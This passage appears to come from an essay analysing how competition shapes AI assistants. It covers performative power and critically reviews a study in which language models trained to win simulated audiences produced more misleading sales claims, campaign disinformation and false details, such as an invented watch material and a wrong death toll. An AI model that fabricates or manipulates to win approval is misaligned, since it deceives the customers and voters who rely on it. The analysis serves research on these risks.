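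This fits the inference that free movement limits influence, but for a different reason. In the advice example, A can still change its users but loses part of the benefit, whereas in *Performative Power* the firm loses the ability to change people at all. That result depends on people knowing what the firm wants from them and what they give up by complying. Someone who gradually stops making their own decisions may not notice giving anything up, so they may see no reason to switch to an equally good assistant. Two assistants also stop being perfect substitutes once one of them has a year of someone's conversations in its memory. The theory therefore supports the claim that free movement limits influence better than any claim that competition between real assistants is enough to prevent it.

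Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss the European competition case about Google's effect on comparison-shopping websites. They conclude that a firm has great performative power only if it has both strong control over where its own users go and a large share of the market. For example, a service that redirects 20% of its users' purchases but has only 5% of the market affects 1% of all purchases.

A small company can still have a large effect on its users. An AI companion app, for example, might greatly affect its regular users while having little effect on a country's population as a whole. The definition allows for this because an investigator can choose which people to include. When studying selection between versions, the relevant group is the company's own users.

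A company could use any A/B test to find a minimum value for its own performative power, because the average effect of one change can't exceed the largest effect the company could have. For example, if breadth is the measure, the 8.8% rise with Meta's V14 is an estimate of this minimum. But performative power includes the effects of better replies as well as manipulation, so a high value shows that a company could gain from influencing people, but not that its influence is harmful.

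### Models that compete for an audience

Competition can also reward harmful behaviour that has no lasting effect on users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

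For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In one version of the training, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought.

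With text feedback, the trained models beat the original models in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
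| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. In a post about a bombing, a trained model reported 80 deaths, while the article reported at least 78.

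El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions from the original Llama and from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the improvement in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers. But this test covered one model and one task, and it doesn't show whether people preferred those descriptions because of any false claims.

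The abstract reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but this was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, and the other model's rate fell. The abstract also reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first was Llama's result with text feedback and the second was Qwen's result without it.

The link between winning and misbehaving is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Qwen was trained without text feedback, its sales pitches became barely more successful, yet its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Something other than success with customers may have caused part of that increase. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase comes from further training alone.

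The experiment is also a limited test of competition. In training, each model's two messages competed with each other, not with messages from a rival company retraining at the same time. The simulated people didn't remember earlier messages, and each model went through the training data once. A false claim could therefore win only by making the current message more attractive. This makes it another single-step hack that myopic training doesn't prevent. The results show that competing for immediate approval can make models less honest, but they don't show that competition selects for influence on later feedback.

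Over several cycles, competition might discourage some of these falsehoods. A customer who buys a watch case because it is advertised as silicone will probably notice if it is made of something else, and may choose another seller next time. Someone who reads the wrong death toll in a post may never find out, so the account that posted it is less likely to lose readers over it.
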